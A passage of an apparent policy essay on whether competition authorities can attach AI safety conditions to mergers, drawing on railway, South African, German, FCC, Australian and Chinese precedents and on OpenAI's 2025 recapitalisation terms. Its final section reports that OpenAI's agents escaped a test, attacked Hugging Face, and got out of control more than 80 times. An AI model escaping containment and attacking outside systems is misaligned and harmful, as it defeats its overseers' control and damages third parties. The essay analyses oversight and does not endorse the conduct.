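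The competition argument for protecting evaluators' access is stronger. Customers can't inspect a model's safety themselves and may rely on outside tests. If Cloudco stopped admitting evaluators, customers would find it harder to compare Labco with its competitors, and a competitor that spent more on safety would gain less from it. The authority would still have to show that customers use the test results, and that Cloudco would have more reason than an independent Labco to hide them. Cloudco could reply that customers would treat refusing access as a bad sign and go elsewhere.

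### Would fewer labs race less?

The arguments so far assume that competition makes AI safer. Many people in AI safety think it makes AI less safe, because a careful lab falls behind. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns of a race to the bottom in which labs sacrifice safety to release the next product sooner. If that is right, a merger might improve safety by removing a competitor.

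The best-known model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

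A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team holds back as long as

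*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the safest level that meets this condition, so it can be more careful when it is far ahead. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − Δ/*e*, or zero if Δ is at least as large as *e*.

Extra teams reduce the average lead. If μ and *e* are both 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. These figures are not estimates for real labs. Under the same assumptions, a merger that reduced three teams to two would make disaster less likely.

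Armstrong and his co-authors found that extra teams also increase the danger when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams increase the danger if capability matters little compared with risk-taking, but can reduce it if capability matters a lot.

A real merger can also change the leader's lead, as well as reducing the number of teams. Take three labs with capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and an *e* of 1. The leader is ahead by 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader buys the second lab and becomes no more capable, its lead grows to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. But if the second and third labs merge and reach 0.8 together, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. Cloudco's purchase could easily have the second effect, since it would give Labco much more compute, helping it catch up.

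Real labs face pressure from both customers and the race, but the race model leaves out customers and the calculation about the safety cut leaves out the race. Amodei's essay describes both a race to the top, which his company has tried to start, and a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". Neither calculation can show which pressure is stronger, and the answer may differ between a lab's products and its research.

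### Why US courts would reject the racing defence

Cloudco could not rely on the race model in an American court. In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the city's second- and third-largest commercial banks wanted to merge. They argued that a larger bank could compete with New York banks for big loans and would bring business to the area. The Supreme Court blocked the merger, holding that a merger which substantially lessens competition is illegal even if it seems beneficial on "some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits". The Court said Congress had already made that choice, so judges should not reconsider it in each case.

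*National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) is closer to AI because the defence was about public safety. The society's code of ethics forbade its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public, which is plausible for structures such as bridges. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. The case concerned an agreement between competitors, but the same reasoning applies to mergers, and a defendant may not justify a merger by arguing that competition itself is the problem.

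Under American law, therefore, an agency may argue that competition gives customers safer models and that a merger would take this away, but a company may not defend a merger by arguing that competition makes models dangerous. The company could still argue, as it could in the EU, that the merger would produce better safety work for customers.

### The 2026 dispute over an antitrust exemption

In September 2026 the leading labs began asking for permission to coordinate in ways that *Professional Engineers* appears to forbid. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to admitting "embedded evaluators", outside teams with access similar to an employee's. He also wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the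 AI industry must slow down* that Amodei asked the US government to mediate such talks or narrowly permit them.

OpenAI had similar worries and asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown could break antitrust law, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption, and a colleague confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

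Felstead had explained the legal risk that June. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), he notes that courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without hearing any justification for it. How much risk the labs run depends on how they arrange the pause:

- If each lab decides for itself, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which can trigger a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one lab's failed test could still stop another lab's work.
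- If the labs formally agree to pause together, the risk is highest.

The features that would make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence that an agreement exists.

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the companies' public statements and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the alleged victims include paying subscribers, who would get slower improvements for their money.

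American officials have shown little sympathy for an exemption. Ferguson said he was suspicious of the labs' request because they also wanted regulations that would keep new competitors out. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and that he left AI policy to the president. Sacks told the labs to slow down if they wanted to, but not to ask for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some members of Congress were friendlier. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but the plaintiffs in the class action say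 that Congress has enacted none.

Europe's leaders differ in emphasis. The EU's antitrust chief argued that competition in AI reduces the risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the EU would bring the labs together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). Both could be right if public rules slowed development and the labs kept competing under those rules.

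Most antitrust specialists who have taken a public position want something short of an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects anonymous answers from a panel of experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One argued that *Professional Engineers* may prevent the agencies from weighing safety against lost competition, and that the agencies lack the expertise to do so anyway. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks existing law already gives the labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Felstead supports a narrow mechanism for safety cooperation but not a general exemption.

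This dispute would affect how an agency saw Cloudco's merger. A merger that left three labs instead of four would make an agreed slowdown easier to keep, just as having fewer advertising groups would make coordination easier in Omnicom/IPG. Someone worried about AI might welcome that, but the FTC would have to count it as harm to competition and might sue to stop the merger.

A safety condition on Cloudco alone avoids most of these problems because it is an order to one company, not an agreement between competitors. It would also burden a large incumbent instead of the small companies that Ferguson wants to protect. This holds only if the condition depends solely on Cloudco's own models. A clause that required Cloudco to pause whenever two other labs paused would tie its output to theirs, and the class-action lawyers could cite it as stronger evidence than public statements.

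## Which merger approvals have carried other public conditions?

To get a safety condition from Cloudco, a competition authority would have to show that customers choose AI models partly for their safety. Some merger laws don't require this, because they allow the authority to pursue other aims. Governments have used such laws to make merger approval depend on how a railway trains its dispatchers or what poor families pay for broadband.

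### American railways and their safety plans

Large American railways need the consent of the Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency that regulates the business side of rail transport, to merge. The Board decides whether a merger is consistent with the public interest, which covers more than competition. The Justice Department may comment, but the Board gives its views no more deference than anyone else's, as Eichelberger explains in *Union Pacific-Norfolk Southern merger to be assessed based on public interest* (2026).

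Safety is part of that public interest. Congress made it federal policy "to promote a safe and efficient rail transportation system", and the Board applies this policy to every merger it reviews. Since 2002, the largest railways have also had to file a safety integration plan explaining how they will carry out each step of the merger safely. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the government's rail safety regulator, reviews the plan. This is the closest precedent to an AI safety condition, because the plan is meant to prevent accidents, not to address prices or market shares.

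The Federal Register's *Regulations on Safety Integration Plans* (1998) describes the two troubled mergers that led to the rule. In February 1996, shortly after the Burlington Northern and Santa Fe railways merged, a freight train derailed at Cajon Pass in California. The conductor and the brakeman died, hazardous cargo burned, and the nearby interstate highway closed for two days. A device at the back of the train should have let the engineer apply the brakes there by radio, but it did not work properly. Field officials knew about the problem with these devices, but nobody had told senior managers at headquarters. The merged company had also created other hazards. For example, it told staff to identify trains by the new initials and the locomotive's number, even though locomotives from the two old fleets could have the same number.

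The other merger, between Union Pacific and Southern Pacific, went wrong on a larger scale. The company cut at least 1,500 jobs, paid experienced Southern Pacific staff to leave, and sent Union Pacific crews onto lines whose operating rules they had not learned. Trains backed up across Texas, and crews and supervisors were overworked. Five employees died in accidents in the summer of 1997, according to the Surface Transportation Board's *Regulations on Safety Integration Plans* (2002), and injuries rose by 9% in 1998. The FRA blamed managers for putting efficiency first. Five deaths are too few to prove that the merger caused them, but the FRA also found faults that clearly came from joining two companies, such as incompatible databases.

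When Norfolk Southern and CSX applied in 1997 to buy a third railway, Conrail, and divide it between them, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) found that their applications did not explain in detail how they would combine operations safely. At the FRA's request, the Surface Transportation Board ordered both companies to write detailed safety plans, and it approved the deal in 1998 after the FRA had accepted them. The two agencies then turned this improvised procedure into a general rule.

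### What a safety integration plan contains

The FRA's half of the rule, in eCFR's *Regulations on Safety Integration Plans* (2002), lists twelve subjects. They include training, signals, track and bridges, hazardous materials, dispatching, road crossings, staffing, capital investment and the compatibility of computer systems. A less predictable subject is corporate culture, for which the companies must describe how their habits and unwritten practices differ and how they will combine them.

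For each subject, the plan must compare the companies' existing rules and describe the rules the merged railway will follow. It must then set out the change step by step, with a budget, staff and dates. If the merger will change people's duties, the plan must give the current and proposed number of employees in each type of job, including the managers who oversee safety. A railway that intends to halve its safety department must therefore disclose this while the Board can still refuse the merger.

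The Board and the FRA divide the work as follows:

1. The railways file the plan with both agencies within 60 days of applying to merge.
2. The FRA decides whether the plan gives "a reasonable assurance of safety at every step". It sends its comments to the Board's environmental staff, who publish them with the plan.
3. The Board decides on the merger. If it approves the deal and adopts the plan, compliance becomes a condition of approval.
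4. The FRA supervises the integration and reports to the Board for up to five years. The railway must follow the plan until it has fully combined the two networks.

A railway can amend its plan by explaining the change to the FRA. The amendment takes effect after 30 days unless the FRA approves or rejects it sooner. This flexibility would suit AI companies, whose testing methods can go out of date within months.

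The FRA cannot veto a merger. Its test is fairly easy to pass, since the plan need only be thorough and workable, and the FRA expected any large railway to meet it. The FRA's power comes afterwards, when it can fine a railway for every day that it departs from the plan, under safety laws that apply with or without a merger. Anyone who knowingly makes a false entry in the required records commits a crime. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the Board can waive the requirement for a plan, or demand one in a merger that the rule does not cover.

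The railway industry's objections in 1999 resemble those made in AI policy debates. Guilford Transportation Industries, a railway company, argued that existing safety rules were enough and that merging railways would regulate themselves because accidents cost money. The Association of American Railroads wanted guidelines instead of binding rules. It warned of micromanagement and of delays that would leave merging railways behind their competitors. The FRA replied that no existing rule dealt with the particular dangers of combining two large networks, and that guidelines would create "an illusion of adequate safety oversight". But the agencies gave way on scope, dropping most smaller mergers and all new railways from the final rule.

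### Have the plans made mergers safer?

There is little evidence on whether the Conrail plans improved safety. They did not prevent trouble, since the chief executives of both buyers later told the Board about safety and operating difficulties. In June 2000 the FRA was still finding trains without proper paperwork for hazardous materials, because of computer problems. Things might have been worse without the plans, but there is no similar merger from those years for comparison.

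After that, the rule was little used for two decades because the largest railways stopped merging with each other. The next such deal was Canadian Pacific's purchase of Kansas City Southern, which the Board approved in March 2023. When the merged company moved its southern American lines onto Canadian Pacific's computer system in May 2025, trains backed up in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The problem caused delays rather than accidents, but it was the kind of failure that the section on computer systems is meant to anticipate.

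The biggest test is Union Pacific's pending $85 billion bid for Norfolk Southern, which would create a coast-to-coast network of about 52,000 route miles. The companies applied in December 2025 with a safety plan attached, but the Surface Transportation Board (2026) found the application incomplete in January, and they reapplied on 30 April. Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern's *Safety Integration Plan* (2026) is more than 160 pages long and was prepared in consultation with the FRA. Each railway would keep its own safety programmes until a joint replacement was ready, and integration would take three years. The companies predict that safety will improve, partly because their networks barely overlap. That is reasonable, since there would be fewer duplicate yards and lines to close than in the mergers of the 1990s, but the companies also have an interest in getting the merger approved.

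The Board accepted the new application in May, paused the case to get more data, and restarted it in August (Surface Transportation Board, *STB Adopts Procedural Schedule for Consideration of UP-NS Merger*, 2026). In September the Board unanimously refused to dismiss the application without a review, according to a Union Pacific (2026) announcement that also reported a "jobs-for-life" agreement with a rail union. Comments and requests for conditions were due on 18 November. Mathews (2026), in *Ya Gotta Read All The Comments*, counted more than 130 new filings. Daily Voice's *Senators, AGs Oppose Union Pacific-Norfolk Southern Merger* (2026) reports that attorneys general from 20 states and the District of Columbia asked the Board to reject the deal.

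Union Pacific's *Timeline Set for UP-NS Merger Decision* (2026) puts the public hearing after 29 March 2027, and BLET, a locomotive engineers' union that opposes the merger, expects a final ruling late that year. The Surface Transportation Board has waived the draft environmental statement, where the public would normally read the FRA's comments on the plan. Unless the Board publishes those comments some other way, outsiders may not see them until the final statement, when it will be harder to respond.

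A similar plan for Cloudco and Labco could compare the companies' pre-release tests and incident procedures, explain which would survive, and give the number of safety staff before and after the merger. It would have to include Labco's arrangement with its external evaluator, so that Cloudco could not quietly drop the evaluator a month after closing. But a plan like this addresses dangers that come from combining two companies. Railway engineers already knew how to inspect a bridge or train a dispatcher, and the risk was that a merged company would stop doing it properly. Some of the danger from frontier models comes from things that neither Cloudco nor Labco knows how to test, and a plan for combining their methods wouldn't help with that.

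### Jobs and ownership in South Africa

The American rule covers one industry. South Africa's Competition Act requires the authorities to consider the public interest in every merger they review, as well as competition. It lists five grounds, which are the merger's effects on:

- a particular industry or region;
- employment;
- the ability of small businesses, and of businesses owned by historically disadvantaged people, to enter a market and grow;
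- the ability of national industries to compete abroad;
- the spread of ownership, particularly among workers and historically disadvantaged people.

The authorities can impose conditions on these grounds, or block a merger, even if the merger does not harm competition. But none of the five grounds is about safety, so even this broad law would probably not support a duty to test AI models.

The best-known case is Walmart's purchase of a majority stake in Massmart, a South African retailer. The deal raised almost no competition concerns, because Walmart had no stores in the country. But unions feared job losses, and several ministers feared that Walmart would replace local suppliers with imports. In May 2011 the Competition Tribunal approved the deal on condition that the merged company make no merger-related job cuts for two years and pay R100 million into a fund to help local suppliers.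 The government and a union thought these conditions too weak and challenged them in the Competition Appeal Court. In 2012 the court ordered the company to reinstate 503 workers dismissed before the merger. It also raised the fund to at least R200 million, after asking a panel of experts, including the economist Joseph Stiglitz, how the fund should work.

The authorities attach public-interest conditions to only a minority of mergers, because most are small and lead to no job losses, but companies planning a large takeover have learned to expect them. When the brewer AB InBev bought SABMiller in 2016, it promised R1 billion for farming and small businesses, and agreed never to make South African workers redundant because of the merger.

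Ownership became more important after Parliament amended the Act in 2018. In 2021 the Competition Commission, which investigates mergers, prohibited the sale of the local Burger King business to an American-backed investment fund because historically disadvantaged people held more than two-thirds of the seller and would hold none of the business afterwards. The Commission had no competition objection. The buyer then promised to invest, hire staff and give workers a 5% stake, and the Tribunal approved the deal within months. The Commission's 2024 guidelines went further and treated wider ownership as something that every merger should promote, whether or not the merger does any harm. An AI safety law drafted this way could require Cloudco to give researchers free compute as a condition of merging, which no American, EU or British authority could easily do.

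Bargaining of this kind does not always win approval for a deal that harms competition. In October 2024 the Tribunal blocked the mobile company Vodacom from buying a stake in Maziv, a fibre network owner, despite large promises about investment and jobs. The Competition Appeal Court allowed the deal in August 2025, after the companies improved their terms.

The Commission polices the employment conditions itself, without a specialist regulator. It depends heavily on trade unions, which take part in merger cases and complain when they suspect a breach. A dispute at Coca-Cola's African bottling company shows how hard this policing can be. The company had accepted limits on redundancies caused by a 2016 merger, then cut jobs in 2019. It said the cuts were due to a new sugar tax and rising costs, while the union blamed the merger. The Tribunal and the Competition Appeal Court disagreed, and in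 2024 the Constitutional Court ruled for the company.

Resolving the dispute took five years, almost entirely because the condition covered only job cuts caused by the merger. If Cloudco promised not to reduce safety testing "as a result of the merger", it could likewise blame any reduction on a new rival or a chip shortage. An unconditional promise to keep testing for a fixed period would leave much less room for dispute.

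### Ministerial authorisation in Germany

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, considers only competition when it reviews a merger. Under section 42 of the German competition act, the economics minister may authorise a merger that the Bundeskartellamt has prohibited if benefits to the whole economy outweigh the harm to competition or an overriding public interest justifies the deal. The Monopolies Commission, an independent panel of experts, advises the minister first. Ministers have received about two dozen applications since 1973 and have granted fewer than half.

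In 2015 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, blocked Edeka, the country's largest supermarket group, from buying about 450 Kaiser's Tengelmann stores. Edeka then asked the economy minister, Sigmar Gabriel, to authorise the deal. The Monopolies Commission advised against it, but Gabriel authorised it in March 2016 to protect about 16,000 jobs, and the commission's chair resigned in protest. Gabriel's main condition was that, before completing the purchase, Edeka sign collective agreements with the unions that secured nearly all of the jobs for at least five years.

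Competing retailers challenged the authorisation in court. In July 2016 a Düsseldorf court suspended it, partly because Gabriel had held private talks with the heads of both companies and so appeared biased. The judges also faulted Gabriel for counting the jobs saved at Kaiser's Tengelmann without properly considering how many Edeka might cut elsewhere. The court never gave a final ruling, because Edeka agreed to pass more than 60 stores to Rewe, its main challenger, and the competitors withdrew their cases. The authorisation took effect that December. A minister who approved Cloudco's merger to protect Labco's safety team would face the same question about net effects, since Cloudco could keep that team and shrink its own.

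Collective agreements also helped Gabriel comply with Germany's ban on merger conditions that put a company under continuous supervision of its conduct. The ban applies to ministers as well as the Bundeskartellamt. A job guarantee that officials had to check every month for five years would come close to breaking it. Gabriel required the agreements before closing, which left the unions to enforce them as parties to a contract.

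An AI safety condition could work similarly. A rule that Cloudco must submit every new model to the Bundeskartellamt for years would closely resemble continuous supervision. But a minister could require Cloudco to sign a five-year contract with an external evaluator before closing, and the evaluator could then sue if Cloudco denied it access. An evaluator that depends on Cloudco for payment or access is less certain to sue than a union, whose members lose their jobs if it does nothing.

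The minister can also authorise mergers on grounds other than employment. In August 2019 Peter Altmaier authorised a joint venture between Miba and Zollern, which make bearings for engines and wind turbines, because their combined know-how would help with the move to cleaner energy. The Monopolies Commission had again advised against it. The companies had to invest €50 million in the business in Germany over five years. AI safety could presumably count as an overriding public interest too. But the minister can only authorise a merger that the Bundeskartellamt has prohibited, so a merger that doesn't harm competition would go ahead without any condition. The power also does not cover deals that the European Commission reviews.

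### Comcast and NBCUniversal

To merge, American telecoms and broadcasting companies need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) as well as the antitrust agencies, because a merger usually transfers licences. Under the Communications Act of 1934, the FCC must find that the transfer serves "the public interest, convenience, and necessity", and the companies have to prove that it does. The FCC can therefore ask them for public benefits without first finding harm to competition.

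The FCC imposed many conditions in January 2011, when it voted four to one to let Comcast, the largest American cable company, buy control of NBCUniversal, which owned a television network and a film studio. Some protected competitors, such as online video services that needed NBC's programmes. Others had little or nothing to do with competition. Comcast had to extend its broadband network to 400,000 more homes, offer poor families with schoolchildren an internet connection for $9.95 a month, and broadcast 1,000 extra hours of local news a year. Most of the conditions lasted seven years.

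The FCC enforced these terms itself, with Comcast filing annual reports, and the results were mixed. Comcast had promised to sell broadband without a television package for $49.95 a month, and in 2012 the FCC investigated whether it was telling customers about this option. Comcast settled by paying $800,000, training its staff and keeping the offer open for another year. The payment was trivial for a company of that size, though the extra year probably cost more.

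Another dispute concerned Bloomberg's business news channel. If Comcast grouped its news channels together, it had to place independent news channels in the same "neighbourhood". Comcast denied that its line-ups contained neighbourhoods in the relevant sense. Bloomberg complained in June 2011, FCC staff largely agreed with it in 2012, and the full commission upheld their decision in September 2013. By then, more than a third of the conditions' seven-year duration had passed. A term such as "adequate testing" could cause the same kind of dispute with an AI company, because it is much more open to interpretation than a price of $9.95.

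Comcast did offer the cheap connection, and it voluntarily continued the programme after the required three years. About 300,000 families had joined by early 2014, a small fraction of those who qualified. But the merger condition may not have been responsible for all of this. David Cohen, who led Comcast's negotiations, later said that the company had planned such a programme before the merger, and that he had held it back because it might appeal to the FCC's chairman as a voluntary commitment. If safety promises became useful in merger talks, an AI company would have the same reason to delay a safety measure until it wanted a merger approved.

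The FCC has no general power over AI, and most frontier labs hold no important licences from it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is an exception because its satellites use licensed radio frequencies. A sale of SpaceX, including xAI, would need the FCC's approval.

### Public benefits in Australia and China

Australia has a separate stage for this kind of argument. Since January 2026, a company whose merger fails the competition test can ask the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission to clear it on the ground that its benefits to the public outweigh the harm. The benefits do not have to concern competition. In October 2023, under an earlier version of this test, the commission approved a takeover of Origin Energy by investors led by Brookfield because it expected them to build renewable power faster and so cut emissions sooner. Origin's shareholders voted the deal down that December, so the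 investors' promises were never tested. Cloudco could use the Australian test to argue that it would make Labco's models safer, and the commission might require it to do so.

China's Anti-Monopoly Law lists a merger's effect on "national economic development" among the factors the antitrust authority considers. When Glencore bought the mining company Xstrata in 2013, the authority made it sell a copper mine in Peru and guarantee supplies to Chinese customers until the end of 2020. A Chinese-led group bought the mine.

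One Chinese condition already governs the supply of AI hardware. In 2020 the authority let Nvidia buy Mellanox, which makes networking equipment, on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying its chips to Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025 the authority announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese competition law and the terms of that approval. It gave no details, but American export controls had by then barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips in China, which must have made the promise difficult to keep. A compute-sharing condition on Cloudco could be difficult to meet for the same reason if it covered researchers or rival labs abroad.

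### A legal ground and an expert regulator

In all of these cases, a statute explicitly allowed the decision-maker to consider more than competition. The FTC and the CMA had no such provision, so they had to present Omnicom's political terms and Vodafone's network investment as remedies for lost competition. Parliament could allow a British minister to consider AI safety in mergers by adding it to section 58.

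How precisely a legislature writes the test also matters. An open-ended test, like the FCC's or the German minister's, could cover AI safety without a new law, but it can also cover whatever else the government of the day wants. The FCC later used its test to obtain promises about news coverage when Skydance bought Paramount. The railway law names safety and, together with the FRA's rule, specifies what companies must document. A company can predict what such a condition will cost, and a court can tell whether the authority has strayed from its purpose.

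Expertise is harder to provide by changing a few words. The FCC already regulated Comcast, and the FRA had inspectors for track, signals and hazardous materials long before anyone asked a railway for a merger plan. In Germany, the experts could only advise, and ministers overruled them in both the Edeka and Miba cases. The United States has no AI regulator with the FRA's powers. If the FTC persuaded Cloudco to write a safety integration plan, the agency could find specialists to read it, but none with the authority to reject the plan, inspect the lab and fine Cloudco for departing from it.

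## Which AI deals already carry safety terms?

In October 2025, seven months after the CMA decided it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, two American states used charity law to make OpenAI accept safety terms as a condition of a different deal. Governments have also attached security terms to AI deals through foreign-investment screening and export controls, and a federal judge included security terms in a monopoly judgment against Google.

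### Why OpenAI needed the states' consent

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) benefits all of humanity. Its business grew within a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled, and that control made it harder to raise money. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the plan, says it would have left the nonprofit as a philanthropic body with no explicit connection to AI safety.

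Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise her. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under state law the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity".

California's charity supervision statute makes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, responsible for protecting charitable assets and holding charities to their founding documents. This responsibility extends to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, as the California Department of Justice (2025) set out in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI.

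Both officials had to ask whether the charity's assets, including its control of a very valuable company, would still serve the charity's purpose. They did not have to find harm to competition. Delaware describes the charity's purpose as including the safe development of AI, so safety was relevant from the start. An FTC lawyer reviewing Cloudco's purchase of Labco would need evidence about customers to show that safety was relevant.

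In 2025, OpenAI revised its plan so that its business would become a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) and the nonprofit would keep control of it. OpenAI called the deal a recapitalisation. In a memorandum dated 27 October, California Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced the next day that she had no objection either.

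### What OpenAI promised

One term requires the new corporation's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. The corporation's founding certificate contains the same rule, so the rule does not depend on the memorandum alone. It is hard to enforce, though, because a director who wants to release a model early for the money can nearly always say that an early release benefits humanity.

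The other main term protects the Safety and Security Committee, which stays on the nonprofit's board and has three powers:

- It oversees how OpenAI handles safety and security when developing and releasing models.
- It can demand precautions, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- It has "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security, under a contract that OpenAI must send to California.

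The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's. He may attend every meeting of the corporation's board and its committees. He also receives the information its directors regularly get, plus any additional safety information they are given.

OpenAI must notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission for the corporation or the loss of its own right to appoint directors. Bonta can hire experts to examine such a change at the nonprofit's expense. He is also entitled to quarterly meetings with senior managers and "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. Delaware gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

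A less noticed term, which resembles compute-sharing, requires the corporation to give the nonprofit the models, research, tools and staff time it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. A nonprofit that took safety research seriously could ask for a lot. But the nonprofit is OpenAI's own parent, and independent researchers get nothing directly from the term.

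OpenAI's terms specify who makes decisions about safety but not what those decisions must be. The memorandum does not mention external evaluators or name any test that a model must pass. A railway's safety integration plan, by contrast, has to describe how the merged company will train its dispatchers.

The first promise in the memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists this alongside safety among the concessions Bonta won. The location of an office has no obvious connection to protecting humanity, so the promise looks like a small case of mission creep.

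### How the states can enforce the terms

Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Bonta also reserved all his other legal rights. But the memorandum sets no fine for a breach and appoints no independent monitor. The nonprofit must pay for any experts who review a change of control, but that clause does not cover inspections of OpenAI's testing.

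The control terms last only while the nonprofit holds a special class of shares, and its board decides whether to give those shares up. California would get 21 days' notice and could then go to court.

Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the deal was meant to give the safety committee a "pretty active role". But Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

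### What the terms did in 2026

The committee's remit includes model development, so it covered the July 2026 experiment in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has told investigators that it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face contacted it. The committee had the authority to demand better containment beforehand, but the memorandum does not require it to publish its decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

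It is also unclear whether the committee played any part in OpenAI's decision to call off a release in September. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee exists to produce that outcome, but managers may well have reached the decision without it. A merger condition that created a similar committee should require it to report its decisions to the authority, at least in confidence, because otherwise nobody outside the company could tell whether the committee was strong or idle.

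Both states responded to the attack by investigating. Bonta announced an inquiry in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware followed with its own subpoena, a year after approving the restructuring.

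On 16 November Bonta sued the nonprofit and the corporation. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not charity law. Bonta could have brought those claims even if OpenAI had never restructured. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

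*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major lab has found. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

The complaint also casts doubt on the memorandum's information clause. Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, being entitled to quarterly meetings for a year had not given him a clear view of OpenAI's incidents. A duty to provide "timely information" lets the company judge what counts, which makes it harder to enforce than, for example, a duty to report every loss of control within 72 hours.

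Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently. But the court orders he wants matter more, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests models and hold it in contempt if it disobeyed. Through the lawsuit, California may therefore end up imposing detailed safety duties on OpenAI that it did not secure when OpenAI needed its consent.

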